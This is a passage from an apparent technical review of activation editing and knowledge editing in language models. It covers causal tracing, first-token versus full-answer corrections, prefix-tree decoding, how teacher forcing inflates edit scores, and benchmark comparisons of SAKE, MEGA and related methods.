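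When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8–16.3 percentage points under the logit lens. The difference was statistically clear in five models. They treat these comparisons as provisional because their software matched records by the text of the question, which could mix up repeated questions. The Qwen3 runs used unique identifiers and gave a similar pattern, clear in three of five models.

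The decodable signal still affects the output. Removing the target's direction at the layer where the logit lens decoded the target best lowered the final margin by 1.4–3.5 logits. Removing the same amount along a random direction changed the margin by less than 0.1 logits.

Removing the direction in the final state associated with token frequency recovered only 1.7–5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5–2.1% for random vectors. In the Qwen3 models it did no better than random. This answer-blind correction could work if the models were simply falling back on common words. There was some evidence that they were, since the average final state gave the chosen wrong token a higher logit than the target in 66.9–82.1% of failures, and its logits correlated with token frequency.

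The target edit also worked during generation. The first token matched the calculated one in at least 97% of cases, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

### Copying from a phrasing that works

A model can answer a question correctly in one prompt format and incorrectly in another. Ruscio and Thompson tried four formats, changing the labels and the instruction but not the question. They found 18 to 45 such questions per model. They then copied activations at the last prompt position from the successful run into the failing one and let the rest of the network compute the answer.

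Copying the last layer's output would always work, because it would reproduce the successful run's logits, so the question is how much earlier a copy can succeed. Copying the successful run's residual state at the start of the last quarter of the layers recovered the target in 55.6–88.9% of cases, compared with 0–12.0% when the state came from a successful run on a different question. The useful content is therefore specific to the question, not just a general readiness to answer. The difference in recovery rates was significant in every model except Qwen2.5-3B, which had only 18 questions.

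Ruscio and Thompson also copied the outputs of one kind of block throughout the last quarter:

| What they copied | From the same question | From a different question | Models with a significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late feed-forward outputs | 50.0–90.0% | 0–9.7% | 8 of 8 |
| Late attention outputs | 24.4–64.0% | 0–35.5% | 2 of 8 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, attention outputs from a different question recovered the target as often as those from the same question (35.5% in both cases), so what they contributed was evidently not the fact. The feed-forward results are more consistent, but the paper did not compare the two kinds of block directly, so it does not establish that feed-forward blocks matter more.

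Copying the outputs of both kinds of block also worked outside the last quarter of the layers, recovering 38.9–74.2% in a band of middle layers and 20.6–45.0% in an early band. Copying the residual state at the layer where the logit lens decoded the answer best was not significantly better than copying it at another layer chosen at random from the same range, though with so few questions per model, a moderate advantage could easily have gone undetected. Still, the earlier version's claim that the support came from late layers no longer held after the corrections.

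The Qwen3 runs, with 60 questions per model, gave similar results. Residual states from the same question recovered 66.7–90.0%, while those from a different question recovered 0–23.3%.

These transfers do not show where in the model the fact originates. An earlier layer may retrieve it, and the blocks Ruscio and Thompson copied may only pass it on or strengthen it.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) used a similar design but found no useful site. It copied the residual stream from a correct run into an incorrect one, a single layer at a time, and no layer or group of layers stood out for recovering the correct token. It measured how much of the correct token's logit returned, whereas Ruscio and Thompson counted how often the token ranked first, so the results are not directly comparable. The paper adds that copying several consecutive layers at once might reveal an effect its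 method missed. It also warns that two sets of hooks on the same layers can interfere and return invalid numbers without an error message. Such numbers could be mistaken for a finding, as could the effects of the double normalisation.

### Damaging a fact and restoring it

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. The method starts with a fact that the model gets right, disrupts the model's access to that fact, and then searches for internal states that can restore that access.

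"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" applied causal tracing to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method runs the model on each statement in three ways. The first run records every internal state. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which makes the model likely to get the answer wrong. The third repeats the noisy run but restores the state recorded in the first run at one token and layer.

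The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring states at the last prompt token in the late layers also had a large effect, as expected.

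Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token fixed at their noisy values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

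This evidence is only indirect for correcting mistakes. The noise always damages the subject, so repairs at the subject's position work well, as expected, but a natural error may arise elsewhere. Ruscio and Thompson studied natural errors but changed states only at the last position, so their results do not show whether changing them at the subject's position would have worked.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It replaces the subject with placeholder tokens instead of adding noise, and counts a success only when the first token of the correct answer ranks first, ignoring differences in formatting. On its scale, 100% means that restoring the clean activations returns accuracy to its original level, and a negative value means that restoring them lowers accuracy.

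### When the prompt contains a competing answer

A prompt can also undo a correction. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US President. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, but goes back to the old one if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. The paper's test set contains only prefixes that had reversed an edit made with at least one of three methods, so it is suitable for studying how reversals happen but not how often.

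To locate the cause, Xie and colleagues ran models edited with ROME or MEMIT on the plain prompt and the prefixed one. They copied one residual state at a time from the prefixed run into the plain run. At the subject's last token, copying had an effect mainly in early layers, where it made the new answer less probable, but still more probable than the old one. At the last prompt token, copying in late layers made the old answer more probable than the new one.

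Attention in the late layers was largely responsible for the old answer's lead on prefixed prompts. When Xie and colleagues set the output of the most suspect attention layers to zero during the prefixed run, the states copied from that run no longer put the old answer ahead. In another test, they removed only the heads whose output favoured the old answer. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, this reduced the old answer's probability on prefixed prompts from 57.2% to 35.6%, but the new answer rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. Most of the lost probability went to other tokens. Similarly, in Ruscio and Thompson's rival edit, suppressing the wrong answer did little to promote the right one.

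Late attention has a clearer role here than in the transfers between phrasings, probably because the prefix names the old answer and attention can copy it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) had found similar copying in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the answer in the prompt over the true one in 96% of cases, and attention blocks contributed more to this preference than feed-forward blocks did. The most active heads attended to the false answer's position even when they favoured the true answer.

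That position is a good place to edit activations. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a single vector that switches a model between copying an answer from the prompt and recalling one from training. They collected 7,642 data points covering 27 kinds of relation. Some texts stated a false answer to the question, and others mentioned the same false answer in an unrelated sentence. The vector is the model's average state with the unrelated texts minus its average state with the relevant ones. Adding it should favour recall, and subtracting it should favour copying.

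To restore recall, Farahani and colleagues added the vector, multiplied by 30, in an early layer at the tokens of the false answer in the prompt. Without this edit, the models almost never gave the true answer. With the edit at the best layer, Gemma2-2B gave the true answer in 66% of cases on PopQA, T5Gemma-2B in 74% and the smaller OLMo-2-1B in 25%. The models also attended less to the false answer and more to the subject. Adding the vector at the subject did not work. Adding it at the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the true answer, and they attribute this to the model having already accepted the text.

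Subtracting only three times the vector induced copying, whether at the false answer, the subject or the last token. This barely affected perplexity, whereas restoring recall increased it sharply. Farahani and colleagues therefore describe copying as easier to induce, but the success rate was lower. In Gemma2-2B, induced copying peaked at 34% on PopQA, about half the peak for recall. The prompt also told the models to copy an answer from the text if it contained one, so restoring recall required overriding that instruction as well.

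To make this edit, the operator needs to know that the text is false and which tokens contain the false answer. The operator does not need to know the correct answer, unlike with the edits that set the target's support.

An edit at the last position can sometimes still be effective. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) ran a model with retrieved text that supported its instructions, and again with retrieved text that conflicted with them. Copying the residual state from the supportive run at the decisive step of the answer shifted the probabilities towards valid answers much more than copying the states at the positions of the retrieved text or the instructions. This edit probably works better than Farahani and colleagues' because the copied state comes from a supportive run on the same task and so already favours the valid answer. Their vector is an average over thousands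 of unrelated facts, so at the last position it can weaken the false answer but can't supply a specific replacement.

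## Experiments on answers of several tokens

*On the Tip of the Tongue* also tested whether its first-token edits led to correct full answers. Ruscio and Thompson applied their target edit, set to the median support of the model's own successes, only at the first decoding step. The model then generated up to 16 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted name. The first token was correct in 82.7–92.5% of failures, depending on the model, but the full answer was correct in 30.5–38.0%.

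The edit still corrected many answers. At the first step, the program also blocked every token without a letter or digit, which might have corrected some answers by itself. On the five Qwen3 models, blocking alone corrected 1.5–5.0% of failures, while blocking plus the edit corrected 20.7–37.1%. Ruscio and Thompson did not run this control on the other eight models, but their counts imply a similar baseline of at most 2–5%, because few correct answers from the unedited models began with a token other than the target.

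Weakening the rival as well did little to improve full-answer success. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined edit raised first-token success from 84.6% to 90.5%, but full-answer success fell from 38.0% to 36.9%. The combined edit helped somewhat more in the Qwen3 models, where it added 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. Across the eight models, full-answer success under the combined edit was 30.5–36.9%.

Between 27% and 45% of the corrected first tokens in Llama-3.1-8B led to a correct answer. The upper bound is 38.0% (the share of failures that ended in a correct answer) divided by 84.6% (the share in which the target token came first). It assumes that every correct answer began with the target token, but accepted names can begin with different tokens. The lower bound assumes that the remaining 15.4% of failures all ended in correct answers that began with another token. Across the eight models, the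 upper bounds run from 35% to 45%.

### When one token is enough

In a different experiment, the first token seems to strongly influence the text that follows. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on undoing weight edits, tested models with 100 edited CounterFact facts. It forced each model to begin with the token that the unedited model would have chosen, then compared up to ten further tokens with the unedited model's own continuation. Without forcing, the first tokens agreed in 0–7% of cases. With the original first token in place, agreement on the later tokens was 36.7–57.3%, depending on the model and the editing method. The paper concludes from this strong influence that a method for undoing edits can train on the first token alone.

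Agreement of about half is well short of restoring the original text. The comparison also lacks a figure for agreement on the later tokens without forcing, which matters because two continuations can share common words whatever their first tokens were. It also measures wording, so a true statement in different words counts against the model.

CounterFact is also poorly suited to studying long answers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that 20,534 of 20,877 target objects in CounterFact are a single token for Llama-3. The forced token was therefore usually the whole answer, and most of the ten-token window covered what came after it. One example from Jiang, Chen and colleagues asks for the language of the song "Du gamla, du fria". The unedited Llama-3-8B answers "Swedish" and adds that Swedish is a North Germanic language, which a model could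 do after "Swedish" without encoding anything about the song.

Still, the two experiments may be compatible if one token suffices when the model already encodes the rest of the answer. In the reversal experiment, the original answer came from the same model before the edit. Ruscio and Thompson deliberately selected questions that the model had failed. Their counts allow a test within one dataset, because they also record how often the unedited model finished correctly after choosing the right first token by itself:

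| Model | Right first token after the edit | Correct full answer after the edit | Correct full answer when the unedited model chose the right first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 38.0% | 87% (124 of 142) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82.7% | 30.5% | 81% (62 of 77) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8% | 33.7% | 86% (101 of 117) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 92.5% | 35.1% | 80% (81 of 101) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.5% | 34.2% | 84% (76 of 91) |
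| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 89.9% | 31.2% | 76% (57 of 75) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.8% | 33.0% | 85% (82 of 97) |
| Mistral-7B | 87.0% | 33.9% | 88% (115 of 130) |

Models completed the answer correctly in 76–88% of cases when they chose the right first token themselves, but in at most 35–45% when the edit supplied it. This would be expected if models usually encode the whole answer when they choose the first token correctly, but often lack part of it when the edit has to supply that token.

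The gap may also arise because the edit changes only the final state at one step, so the cached keys and values still come from a run that would have given a wrong answer. An experiment could separate the two explanations by supplying the first token on questions that the model fails in one format and answers fully in another. Ruscio and Thompson found such questions for their transfers between phrasings, but they scored the transfers only on the first token.

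The pooled rates probably overstate how well the edit works on long names, because some PopQA answers are only one token long. First-token success rose steeply between the 0.6B and 14B versions of Qwen3, but the upper bound on the share of correct completions stayed between 39% and 46%. Size may still matter, since a larger model fails on fewer and presumably harder questions.

### Biases and shared first tokens

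A logit bias has to change its target at every step. To produce "New Delhi", the program favours "New" at the first step and "Delhi" at the second, assuming each word is one token, and then stops applying the bias. The program also has to track how much of the answer the model has written. If the model opens with "The capital is", a schedule tied to step numbers favours "Delhi" before the model has written "New". Leaving both biases on throughout avoids the schedule, but the model may then begin with "Delhi" or write "New" twice.

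Biasing only the first token leaves the choice between names that share it. The probability of a two-token name is a product:

p(New Delhi) = p(New) · p(Delhi | New)

A logit bias on "New" at the first step changes only p(New), so it raises the probabilities of "New York" and "New Delhi" by the same factor. Suppose the correct answer is "New Delhi", but after "New" the model gives "York" a probability of 90% and "Delhi" 10%. Even if "New" is forced, sampling the next token gives the correct city only 10% of the time. A logit bias of 3 on "Delhi" at the second step raises its probability to 69%.

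Ruscio and Thompson found that some of the first tokens their edit recovered also begin the name of another entity that answers the same kind of question. They do not give rates, and they note that the overlap alone doesn't show which entity the model went on to name. Such overlaps are more common when the first token is a word fragment, since one fragment can begin many surnames.

### How a prefix tree works

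A prefix tree stores allowed answers by their opening tokens, so answers that start with the same tokens share a branch until they differ. For the list "New York", "New Delhi" and "Paris", the root has two branches, "New" and "Paris", and the "New" branch splits into "York" and "Delhi".

At the first step, the decoding program sets the logits of all tokens except "New" and "Paris" to minus infinity, then picks between those two using the model's scores. If it picks "New", it allows only "York" and "Delhi" at the next step. After "York", it allows only the end of the answer, or also "City" if the list contains "New York City". When a branch of the tree has only one possible next token, the program has to output that token, so a tree with one answer forces the whole string.

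The branches of a prefix tree have to match the tokens the model would actually use. A tokenizer can split the same name differently at the start of a line and after a space, so Ruscio and Thompson found their target tokens by tokenizing the prompt, a space and the answer together.

The tree guarantees an answer from the list, but it can distort the choice among them. Suppose that without constraints the model would start with "New" in 30% of cases and "Paris" in 20%. After "New" it strongly prefers "Orleans", which is not on the list, and gives "York" 10% and "Delhi" 5%. Ignoring whatever follows a finished name, the probabilities are:

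| Answer | Without constraints | Rescaled over the three whole names | With the prefix tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 3% | 12.2% | 40% |
| New Delhi | 1.5% | 6.1% | 20% |
| Paris | 20% | 81.6% | 40% |

Greedy decoding through the tree picks "New" (60%) over "Paris" (40%) and then "York", although the model assigned "Paris" almost seven times the probability of "New York" as a complete answer. This happens because the tree rescales the probabilities at each branch separately, so at the root, most of the probability of "New" comes from a city that the tree later excludes. If the list is short, the program can avoid this by calculating the probability of each complete name and choosing the most probable one.

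The list determines which errors the tree can correct. If it holds only the accepted names of the right answer, whoever made it already knew the answer. A list of all cities is answer-blind, and it stops the model from naming a country or starting an explanation. But Ruscio and Thompson describe the usual factual error as a plausible answer of the correct type, such as the wrong city for a birthplace, and a tree of cities doesn't prevent that.

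### Forcing the whole name

Forcing every token of "New Delhi" avoids the ambiguity of forcing only "New", but the operator must still decide where the name goes. If the prompt ends with "The capital of India is", the name can come next. If the prompt is a bare question, the model might have started its answer with "The capital of India is", and forcing the name at the first step replaces that opening.

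The forced string can also be ungrammatical in context. If the text so far is "George Rankin worked as an", forcing "politician" produces "an politician", which the answer check used for PopQA would still accept. Inflected languages have many more such cases, because the form of a name may depend on the words around it.

Forcing also doesn't determine what the model writes next. The old keys and values at the prompt remain, so the model might write "New Delhi" and then describe another city. In the reversal experiment, continuations after a forced first token often differed from the original ones, but the experiment's agreement measure can't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a contradiction.

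### One vector for several tokens

A write to the final state at one step cannot supply the second token of a name, because it leaves nothing in the cache. Repeating the same write at every step can make the model repeat the first token. Once the model has written "New", it normally gives another "New" a low score. Suppose "York" leads "New" by 5 logits at the second step. If the write raises "New" by 3 relative to "York", the model still continues correctly, but a rise of 6 produces "New New". Setting the support for "New" to a fixed level, as in Ruscio and Thompson's edit, would be riskier to repeat, because it would cancel the normal drop after the first "New".

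Methods such as ROME and MEMIT put the vector at the subject's last token instead, and optimise it for the whole target. For "New York", the search for the vector d maximises

log p(New | prompt, d) + log p(York | prompt, New, d)

The second term uses teacher forcing, so it scores "York" with "New" already in the input. The query at "New" differs from the query at the end of the prompt, so attention can read different information from the cache at each step. One fixed vector can therefore raise the probability of "New" at the first step and "York" at the second.

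This works well for short names. Park and Jo tested MEMIT on targets of one to four tokens from KAMEL, a set of Wikidata facts with answers of varying length. They chose 200 facts for each length and replaced the true object with another object of the same relation. The table shows the share of edits after which the model generated the new object. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, which do not generate text from left to right. Park and Jo paired LLaDA with Llama-3, a model of similar size, and Dream with Qwen2.5, whose weights were the starting point for Dream's training.

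| Tokens in the target | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

In Llama-3, the decline is close to what we would see if each token had a small, independent chance of failing. With a 98% chance of success per token, all four tokens would be correct 92% of the time, compared with the measured 89%. The comparison is rough because the facts differ from row to row. These are weight edits, but the result suggests that one vector at the subject can encode a short sequence if it is optimised over the whole sequence. The poor completions in *On the Tip of the Tongue* are therefore not evidence that every single-site intervention must fail on longer names.

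### Why masked diffusion models lose the rest of the name

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of mask tokens in place of the answer. It predicts a token for every masked position at once, fills in one or more (usually those with the most confident predictions), and runs again on the partly completed answer. Attention works in both directions, so each position can use the tokens after it as well as those before.

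Park and Jo adapted MEMIT by optimising the vector to predict every target token while the whole answer was masked. This matches only the first step of generation. If the answer is "New York", for example, once the model has filled in "New" it has to predict "York" from a partly masked answer, which the optimisation didn't cover.

This explanation was tested on LLaDA edits after which the model predicted every target token correctly from a fully masked answer. The model was then run again with the correct first token revealed. At least one remaining token became wrong in 33.1% of cases for two-token targets, 35.1% for three and 53.4% for four. Revealing a correct token caused these errors, so they cannot be the effect of an earlier mistake. With two tokens revealed, the failure rate was about 19% for targets of three and four tokens.

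Bidirectional attention may contribute. In Llama-3, later tokens cannot change the activation at the subject's last token, but in LLaDA the answer positions can. Filling in an answer token may therefore change both the key that the edited weights respond to and the input from which the model predicts the next token.

Park and Jo addressed this by revealing random subsets of the target tokens while optimising the vector. On four-token targets, efficacy rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. On paraphrased prompts it remained low, rising from 14% to 36% in LLaDA and from 20% to 60% in Dream. Random subsets also worked better than revealing tokens from left to right. For three-token targets, they beat the next-best way of choosing positions by 14.5 percentage points in LLaDA and 5 in Dream.

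The remedy also improved methods other than MEMIT. AlphaEdit, a related method that restricts the weight change to protect other knowledge, rose from 34% to 91% on four-token targets in LLaDA. PMET, which optimises attention and feed-forward outputs together but writes only the feed-forward part into the weights, improved less, from 57% to 67%.

### Targets of a hundred tokens or more

Some researchers want to install passages much longer than a four-token name. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied code, mathematical derivations, poetry and news. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT had low efficacy on material to which the unedited model gave a low probability. When they cut the same items to different lengths, changes to the prompt had less influence on the probability of longer targets, and edits with longer targets succeeded less often. Methods that edit one token's state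 performed poorly on targets of more than 100 tokens.

They call this an "efficacy barrier" and state it as a proposition. But the formula only indicates whether the target becomes the model's most probable output after the best available edit at one token. It does not show that the limit must fall with length, so the claim depends on the experiments.

AnyEdit splits the target into chunks, either of fixed length or at sentence boundaries. It then works through them in order:

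1. It feeds the model the prompt and all the chunks so far.
2. It searches for a change to the hidden state at the last token that makes the model generate the next chunk.
3. After repeating this for each chunk, it updates the weights so that the model produces the altered states by itself.

After the edited model writes one chunk, the state at the end of that chunk should lead it to write the next. Each edit then has to influence only a short stretch of nearby text, so the method avoids relying on a single edit at the subject, whose effect fades as the answer continues. The method depends on the model reproducing each chunk closely enough to reach the state that was edited, so an early departure from the target could prevent later edits from working.

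*AnyEdit* justifies splitting the target into chunks with the chain rule of mutual information, which divides the information shared by the prompt and the whole target into one term per chunk. The derivation assumes that once the text of a chunk is known, its edited hidden state adds no information. This is a doubtful argument against interference between edits, because the altered keys and values stay in the cache, where an edit made for the second chunk could still affect the fifth.

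The paper reports an average improvement of 21.5% over strong baselines on three datasets of long targets. One of these is its own EditEverything, which has entries of up to 458 tokens. The scores measure similarity to the target, both in word overlap and in meaning as represented by a language model, so a passage with the wrong date can still score well on both. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed-length chunks cut across the logical structure of the text. They instead place chunk boundaries where a measure of surprise indicates a change in meaning, and they report better results on mathematics, code and narrative.

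### How teacher forcing inflates scores

Teacher forcing suits the search for a vector, but it is misleading as a test of the edited model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the evaluator appends the entire correct answer to the question and runs the model once to get a prediction at every answer position. The model therefore predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from the ones it would have written itself.

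Suppose the target is "New York" and the edited model would begin its answer with "Paris". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator marks the first token wrong and supplies "New", and the model then predicts "York". The edit scores 50%, even though the model would not produce "New York" on its own. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that methods which change the parameters aggressively often do well under teacher forcing but much worse when the model has to continue from its own tokens.

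Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual scores with a test closer to ordinary question answering. They applied one edit at a time to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using six methods, although one of the methods did not work with Llama-3-8B. Besides zsRE and CounterFact they used QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions they had built from three question-answering datasets, and kept only those that the unedited model got wrong. Average efficacy fell by roughly half:

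| Dataset | Usual editing test | Question-answering test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Teacher forcing accounts for only part of the drop, because the tests differ in four ways. The question-answering test puts instructions before the question, has the model continue from its own tokens, lets it stop at a natural end rather than at the length of the correct answer, and uses another language model to judge the result rather than counting matching tokens. Cutting the output to the length of the correct answer also hides errors. "New York, or possibly Paris" passes if the test scores only the first two tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing and this truncation together.

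The size of the drop varied widely by method. In Llama-3-8B on QAEdit, ROME's score fell from 98.7% to 69.1%. GRACE, which stores replacement activations and writes one in when the current activation is close to a stored key, fell from 99.9% to 1.8%. Yang and colleagues say that models edited with GRACE mostly failed because they gave the correct answer and then added wrong information. GRACE's matching of activations to stored keys was also fragile. Adding instructions before the question, with the rest of the usual test unchanged, lowered its score in Llama-3-8B from 99.8% to 41.2%, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%.

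Teacher forcing can explain very little of the drop in MEMIT's score on CounterFact, from 99.8% to 88.2%, in Llama-3-8B. By Park and Jo's count, 98% of the targets are one token long for this model. A one-token answer has no earlier answer tokens to supply, so teacher forcing gives the same prediction as ordinary generation. The other three changes must therefore be responsible for nearly all of the drop.

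For their results by answer length, Park and Jo let the models generate text instead of using teacher forcing. They stop each output after as many tokens as the longer of the old and new answers, and count the edit as successful if the new answer appears. Their 89% success rate for four-token targets in Llama-3 is therefore evidence that the model can write the new answer, but it doesn't show what the model would have written afterwards.

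## Benchmark trials of activation editing

Ruscio and Thompson's edits needed the correct token for each question when the model answered it. A practical editing method has to prepare its edit once, from a single statement of the fact, and then apply it to questions worded in unforeseen ways. Its designers have to decide how to compute the edit, where to apply it and which questions should trigger it. The trigger, or gate, explains much of the difference between published scores.

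### Early methods

*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced REMEDI, which writes an attribute into the model's representation of an entity. REMEDI runs the model on a text that states the attribute, such as "is in Rome", and takes the internal state that encodes the attribute. A learned linear map turns this state into a vector, which REMEDI adds to the residual stream at the entity's last token, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower". The map is trained on many examples, so REMEDI doesn't have to search for a new vector for each new attribute.

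GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues' *Aging with GRACE* (2023), stores a key and a replacement activation for each edit. The key is the model's activation at a chosen layer when it processes the edit prompt. GRACE then searches for a replacement that makes the model give the new answer. On later queries, GRACE uses the replacement only if the current activation at that layer lies within a set radius of the key.

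### Mapping one set of states onto another

Most editing methods fit the new fact to a single prompt, and in *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) blame this for the methods' poor results on other wordings. SAKE learns from many prompts at once. To change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, SAKE first has a language model write 100 paraphrases of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", each of which should lead directly to the answer. The model being edited then processes these prompts, both alone and after an instruction to repeat the sentence ending in "Paris". Its final states at the last token form the source distribution.

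The model then runs on the same prompts, preceded by an instruction not to mention "Paris" and to repeat the sentence ending in "Rome". The resulting states form SAKE's target distribution. The edit is meant to make the model behave as it does when the prompt supplies the new answer, but without the added instruction.

The edit itself is an affine map, m(h) = Ah + b, which gives the source states the mean and covariance of the target states. With μ for the means and Σ for the covariances, and s and t for source and target, the formulas are

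A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

b = μ_t − Aμ_s

If both distributions are normal, this map is the optimal transport from one to the other. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations.

Matching the standard deviation as well as the mean can change the model's answer. Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 3 over the source prompts, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 over the target prompts. For an unusual paraphrase where this difference is −10, adding the gap between the means, 9, raises it only to −1, so the model still answers "Paris". The affine map also shrinks each deviation from the mean to a third, which raises the difference to 3, so the model answers "Rome".

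SAKE applies the map only if the Euclidean distance between the new prompt's embedding and the centre of the source prompts is below a threshold (6.75 on CounterFact). Scialanga and colleagues tested the first 2,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and ran the baselines themselves:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 97.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% |
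| GPT-2 XL | Difference of means, same gate | 85.1% | 35.5% | not reported |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.6% | 73.7% | 82.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | SAKE | 97.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Difference of means, same gate | 91.1% | 40.7% | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 100.0% | 68.2% | 93.5% |

The difference-of-means baseline uses the same prompts and gate as SAKE, so SAKE's gain of more than 40 points in generality comes from the part of its map beyond the shift in means. The gain is large for a covariance estimated from so few prompts, since the states have 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. The estimate is unusable without regularisation, which Scialanga and colleagues set fifty times higher for Llama than for GPT-2 XL.

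SAKE edits the final state, after the last layer, so no later block can undo the change. This probably helps when the prompt disputes the edit, since Xie and colleagues found that late attention could bring back the old answer after a ROME edit. In a test on 150 edits, prompts gave the new answer and then objected that it contradicted what the speaker knew, or insisted on the old answer. SAKE still produced the new answer in 92–99% of cases, compared with 1–33% for ROME. The drawback is that, like any edit to the final state, SAKE's change leaves nothing in the cache for later tokens. CounterFact hardly tests this because most of its answers are one token long.

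SAKE was also tested on Popular, a set of 885 edits to well-known subjects from the RippleEdits benchmark. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, one kind of question asks for the profession of Prince's sibling. Another identifies Prince only as the founder of Paisley Park Records and asks for his sibling. SAKE correctly answered 50.0% of the first kind and 33.3% of the second on GPT-2 XL, and 44.3% and 27.6% on Llama-2-7B. All four scores were higher than ROME's. However, a language model wrote the prompts used to build these edits, and the prompts included implications of the new fact along with their answers, so the scores depend partly on whether the prompts covered the implication being tested. SAKE does not cover reversed relations.

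### Writing at several layers

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) asked whether the last layer is the best place to edit. They compared unedited models with models edited by ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning or examples placed in the prompt. For each attention and feed-forward block, they measured how much the log-probability of an answer rises when the block's output is added to the residual stream. After successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the increase for the new answer, while both kinds of block lowered the log-probability of the old one.

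MEGA applies a SAKE-style transport map at many layers within a chosen window. For each layer, it collects source and target states at the last token, reduces them to 512 principal components, and fits a map between them. During a query, it changes the attention output so that the sum of this output and the layer's input matches the mapped state. The gate works as in SAKE.

The comparison used 120 CounterFact edits, on which Cao and colleagues reran SAKE. The rows below are for GPT-2 XL, whose 48 layers are numbered from 0 to 47:

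| What the map changes | Layers | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final state (SAKE) | 47 | 99% | 85% | 83% |
| Input plus attention output (MEGA) | 15–40 | 99% | 93% | 87% |
| Input plus attention output | 31–47 | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Input plus attention output | 30 only | 63% | 56% | 94% |
| Residual stream | 15–40 | 98% | 89% | 87% |
| Attention output alone | 15–40 | 98% | 79% | 87% |
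| Attention output alone | 31–47 | 23% | 27% | 93% |
| Feed-forward output alone | 15–40 | 3% | 3% | 99% |

MEGA scored 8 points higher in generality and 4 points higher in locality than the single late layer, but did not improve efficacy. The gains were similar on Llama-2-7B, where it used layers 13 to 31. Cao and colleagues picked the best window of layers for each dataset and model, which may explain some of the advantage.

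The results only partly support the idea that middle-layer attention is special. A window that begins at layer 31 did equally well when the edit changed the sum of the input and the attention output. That sum is the residual stream halfway through the layer, so MEGA is close to an ordinary residual-stream edit repeated at many layers. The depth of the window mattered much more when the edit changed only the attention output. The table doesn't isolate the effect of using several layers, because MEGA also differs from SAKE in its use of principal components and its threshold.

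On 120 edits from Popular, both methods averaged 50% over five measures on GPT-2 XL. MEGA raised efficacy from 45% to 80%, but accuracy on questions like the one about the sibling's profession fell from 60% to 28%. On Llama-2-7B, SAKE scored 13% on such questions in this rerun, compared with the 44% that Scialanga and colleagues had reported. The rerun used a subset of the edits and a different paraphrase generator. It may also have used fewer implications per edit, since Cao and colleagues generated 10 for their own method, while Scialanga and colleagues had used about 50 for Llama-2-7B.

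### What a narrow gate does to the scores

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, compute a shift vector for each edit from 512 pairs of sentences. For an edit that changes the maker of the Apple A5 chip from Apple to Google, both sentences in a pair describe the chip in the same words, but one names Apple and the other Google. Principal component analysis condenses the states from each side, and a trained linear layer turns the two results into a vector r. When the gate is open, every layer adds

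α · sign(h · r) · r

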